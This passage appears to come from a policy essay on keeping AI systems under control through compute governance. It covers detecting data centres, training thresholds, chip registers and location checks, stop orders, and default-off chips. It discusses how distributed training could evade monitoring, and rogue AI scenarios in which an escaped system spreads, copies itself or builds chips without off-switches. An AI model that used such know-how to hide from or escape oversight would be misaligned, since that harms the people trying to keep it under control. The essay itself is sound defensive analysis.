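The choice then depends on how much damage a disloyal part could do. Suppose a restricted part produces 80 units of work and a free one produces 100, but one free part in a thousand rebels. If a rebellion destroys 10,000 units, the average loss is 10 units per free part, and the free parts are still better by 90 to 80. If it destroys a million units, the average loss is 1,000 per part, and the restrictions are well worth having. A system can therefore give its parts more freedom if it can contain rebellions. Otherwise, it may reasonably accept slower,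 less intelligent parts to stay in control.

### Why large sites are easy to find

People and governments who want to control an AI system from outside first have to know where it is. Today this is fairly easy. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* puts the power demand of the largest training runs in 2025 at well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. Nearly all of that power becomes heat that the site has to release. Electricity records, satellite photographs and infrared cameras can all reveal such a site, and its owner cannot move it quickly.

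*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or limit AI hardware. The case for targeting hardware is that it is easier to detect, withhold from buyers, and measure than data or algorithms are, since regulators can count the operations it performs. However, power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring it would raise false alarms.

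Spreading the work over many sites makes each one harder to notice, though the total heat stays the same. A 100-megawatt system spread evenly over 10,000 sites would use 10 kilowatts at each, about as much as eight households. The low-communication training methods that Google and others have developed make this more practical than it was a few years ago.

A finished model can also run on scattered computers. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes networks that split a single request among possibly unvetted machines in different places. Several monitoring methods that suit large clusters work poorly on these networks. Monitoring is harder still when anyone can download a model's parameters, because no single company then decides where it runs. Even so, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that running such a model at large scale requires many specialised chips, most of which are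 in large, expensive clusters.

More efficient chips could make a superintelligence harder to detect even if it stayed in one place. If engineers came close enough to the Landauer limit to fit the work of one of today's gigawatt sites into a single room, a superintelligence there would be easy to switch off once somebody found it, but its power use would no longer reveal it.

### Rules for large clusters

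Current laws mostly select models for attention by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The proposals would also limit the hardware.

| Rule | Status | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10²⁵ operations in training | Safety evaluations and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Law | 10²⁶ operations in training | Transparency and incident reports |
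| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations in training, or a cluster capable of 10²⁰ per second | Reports to the government |
| Proposed international agreement | Proposal, 2025 | 10²² operations in training | Approval and monitoring |
| Same proposal | Proposal, 2025 | 10²⁴ operations in training | Ban |
| Same proposal | Proposal, 2025 | Cluster equal to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

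*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. The coalition would also restrict research into better training algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival.

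The limits in the proposal are consistent with each other. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. A site with a million H100s could in principle do the same in about 17 minutes. The proposal therefore has little effect on small laboratories but covers nearly everything the largest companies do.

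*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise proposes a worldwide "pause button" that would act on chips, clusters and supply chains. Such plans often include a register of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one in which owners tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and every sale updates the record.

The speed of light can help check the register. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the answer comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal could make a longer round trip in that time. Slow electronics can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than a million dollars over several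 years.

All these plans assume that advanced chips remain scarce, specialised and traceable. Scher and colleagues say so, and in 2025 they thought their agreement would work if governments adopted it immediately. Only a few companies, mainly TSMC, Samsung and Intel, can now make the most advanced chips, so a small number of governments could require changes to nearly all such chips. But Ansari notes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. A meter built into each chip to count its operations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, and by then chip making may be less concentrated.

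### The strongest doubts

Training thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that training efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need 10²⁴ in about two years. Lawmakers can lower a threshold, but each time they do, it covers more work that is harmless. A limit on training operations may also miss gains made after training, when developers let a model reason for longer or use it to teach a smaller one.

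Rahman, who also works at MIRI, simulated training spread over many small sites. The simulation suggests that a determined developer could exceed every current or proposed training threshold without any site being large enough to need registration. Spreading the work out would be less efficient and therefore more expensive. The estimates also go well beyond experience, since the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the proposed limit for a ban.

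A scattered operation still needs chips, money and staff, and Rahman's remedies rely on this. He proposes a chip register with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a limit on an unregistered cluster's total memory as well as its speed. Memory matters because it determines how large a model one site can hold. More sites also mean more people who might talk. If each of 300 sites has an independent 1% chance per year that somebody reports it, the chance of at least one report within a year is 95%. Rahman expects registers and whistleblowers to work well against companies but less well against governments, which can hide purchases and punish informants.

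Some critics reject the whole approach. Ansari discusses Milton Mueller's argument that AI hardware is just distributed computing, so governing it would require controlling computing in general. This overstates the case today, because the leading systems depend on rare chips in enormous buildings, but it would be much more persuasive if ordinary computers could do the same work. The approach also faces political objections. A government that depends on imported chips may not accept a foreign power's right to monitor them or turn them off, and a register of every large computer could also help an oppressive state.

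### What a stop order needs

How easily people can stop a system depends on how closely its parts work together. If a model's chips exchange results at every layer, switching off one rack can halt the rest, because they need its results to continue. A loosely coupled system keeps running when it loses a site. Engineers design training runs this way so they survive broken chips, but it also means a government has to reach nearly every site to stop the run. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all of a network's suspected sites at the same time.

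A stop order requires a complete list of the parts, a working link to each, proof that the order is genuine, and parts that obey it. The parts don't need to agree with one another, since each can halt as soon as the order arrives. Even if 99.9% of a million parts receive the order and halt, a thousand are still running. If each running part could copy itself once a day, there would be about a million again in ten days.

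A part that goes silent may have stopped, or it may have lost its link and still be running. Whoever sent the stop order needs other evidence that it has stopped, such as a power meter reading or a report from an inspector at the site.

On Earth, a signal takes at most a tenth of a second to arrive, so nearly all the delay comes from people and institutions. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how the United States could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. If the company did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They might also struggle to find the hardware. In two recent cases, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

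In July 2026 the US Department of Energy told data centres on the East Coast to run on their own generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October allowed for similar instructions to large electricity users (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Both measures were meant to protect the electricity supply, and both relied on large sites being able to run without the grid. An order to shut down an AI system would therefore have to cover the generators and their fuel too.

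If the system has spread around the world, the remaining options are drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, considers a shutdown of the global internet, electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. An internet shutdown would keep the parts from working together but would not switch any of them off. It would also block stop orders sent over the same network, so the authorities would have to send them first or use another channel.

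### Parts that halt by default

A safer design makes each part stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run. A train's dead man's handle works the same way, applying the brakes if the driver lets go. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes this design for AI chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. Such a chip cannot receive new permission either, so it will eventually stop by itself.

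In Petrie's design, each chip contains thousands of small security circuits, and each of them controls some operation that the chip cannot do without. They work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every circuit has an allowance of zero and blocks its operation.
2. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever has the authority to approve the chip's use.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number, which the circuit checks. An old licence will not work because it contains a different number.
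4. The circuit adds a fixed amount to its allowance and subtracts one for each operation.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the operation stops.

Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. A weaker version could use security features that many chips already have. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that a software update could add this version to some existing chips within a year. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which a chip with an expired licence may slow down instead of stopping.

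Default-off parts and ordinary stop orders fail in different circumstances:

| Situation | Part that runs until told to stop | Part that needs renewed permission |
|---|---|---|
| The link works and the authority wants a stop | Stops when the order arrives | Stops when its allowance runs out |
| Somebody cuts the link | Keeps running | Stops when its allowance runs out |
| The authority's own system breaks down | Keeps running | Stops, although nobody wanted it to |
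| A thief steals the authority's signing key | May stop on a false order | May keep running on false permission |

A system can use both methods, with a stop order for speed and expiring permission for any part the order does not reach.

The allowance should be small enough that a cut-off part doesn't run for long, but large enough that a brief network failure doesn't shut it down. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. That may suit a data centre, but a mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience more than 2,700 years in a day. An allowance measured in operations deals with this better than one measured in hours, because a faster chip uses it up sooner.

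To work without interruption, each part needs an allowance that lasts at least as long as a request and its reply take to travel. Between opposite sides of the Earth, that is 190 milliseconds. For the solar swarm, it is 22 minutes, or 42 subjective years for the million-fold mind. Local authorities could renew permission more often, but then the centre would have to trust them to stop when it told them to.

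Whoever holds the signing key decides which chips can run. A thief could approve any chip, and if every copy of the key were lost, all the chips would stop for good. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together. If any three of five key holders can approve a licence, a thief has to compromise three of them. The chance of that is about one in 100,000 if each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that an accident leaves too few able to sign is equally small if each has a 1% chance of being unavailable. If the key holders are governments, however, their decisions will hardly be independent, and countries without a key may refuse to buy the chips.

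Default-off chips would help most with a system that depends on hardware others make. They do not address chips already in use that lack the necessary security features, and Ansari judges that the built-in version still needs research and development. They also cannot undo what part of the system did before it stopped. A superintelligence that could manufacture its own chips could leave out the off-switches, so the method protects people only while they control how chips are made.
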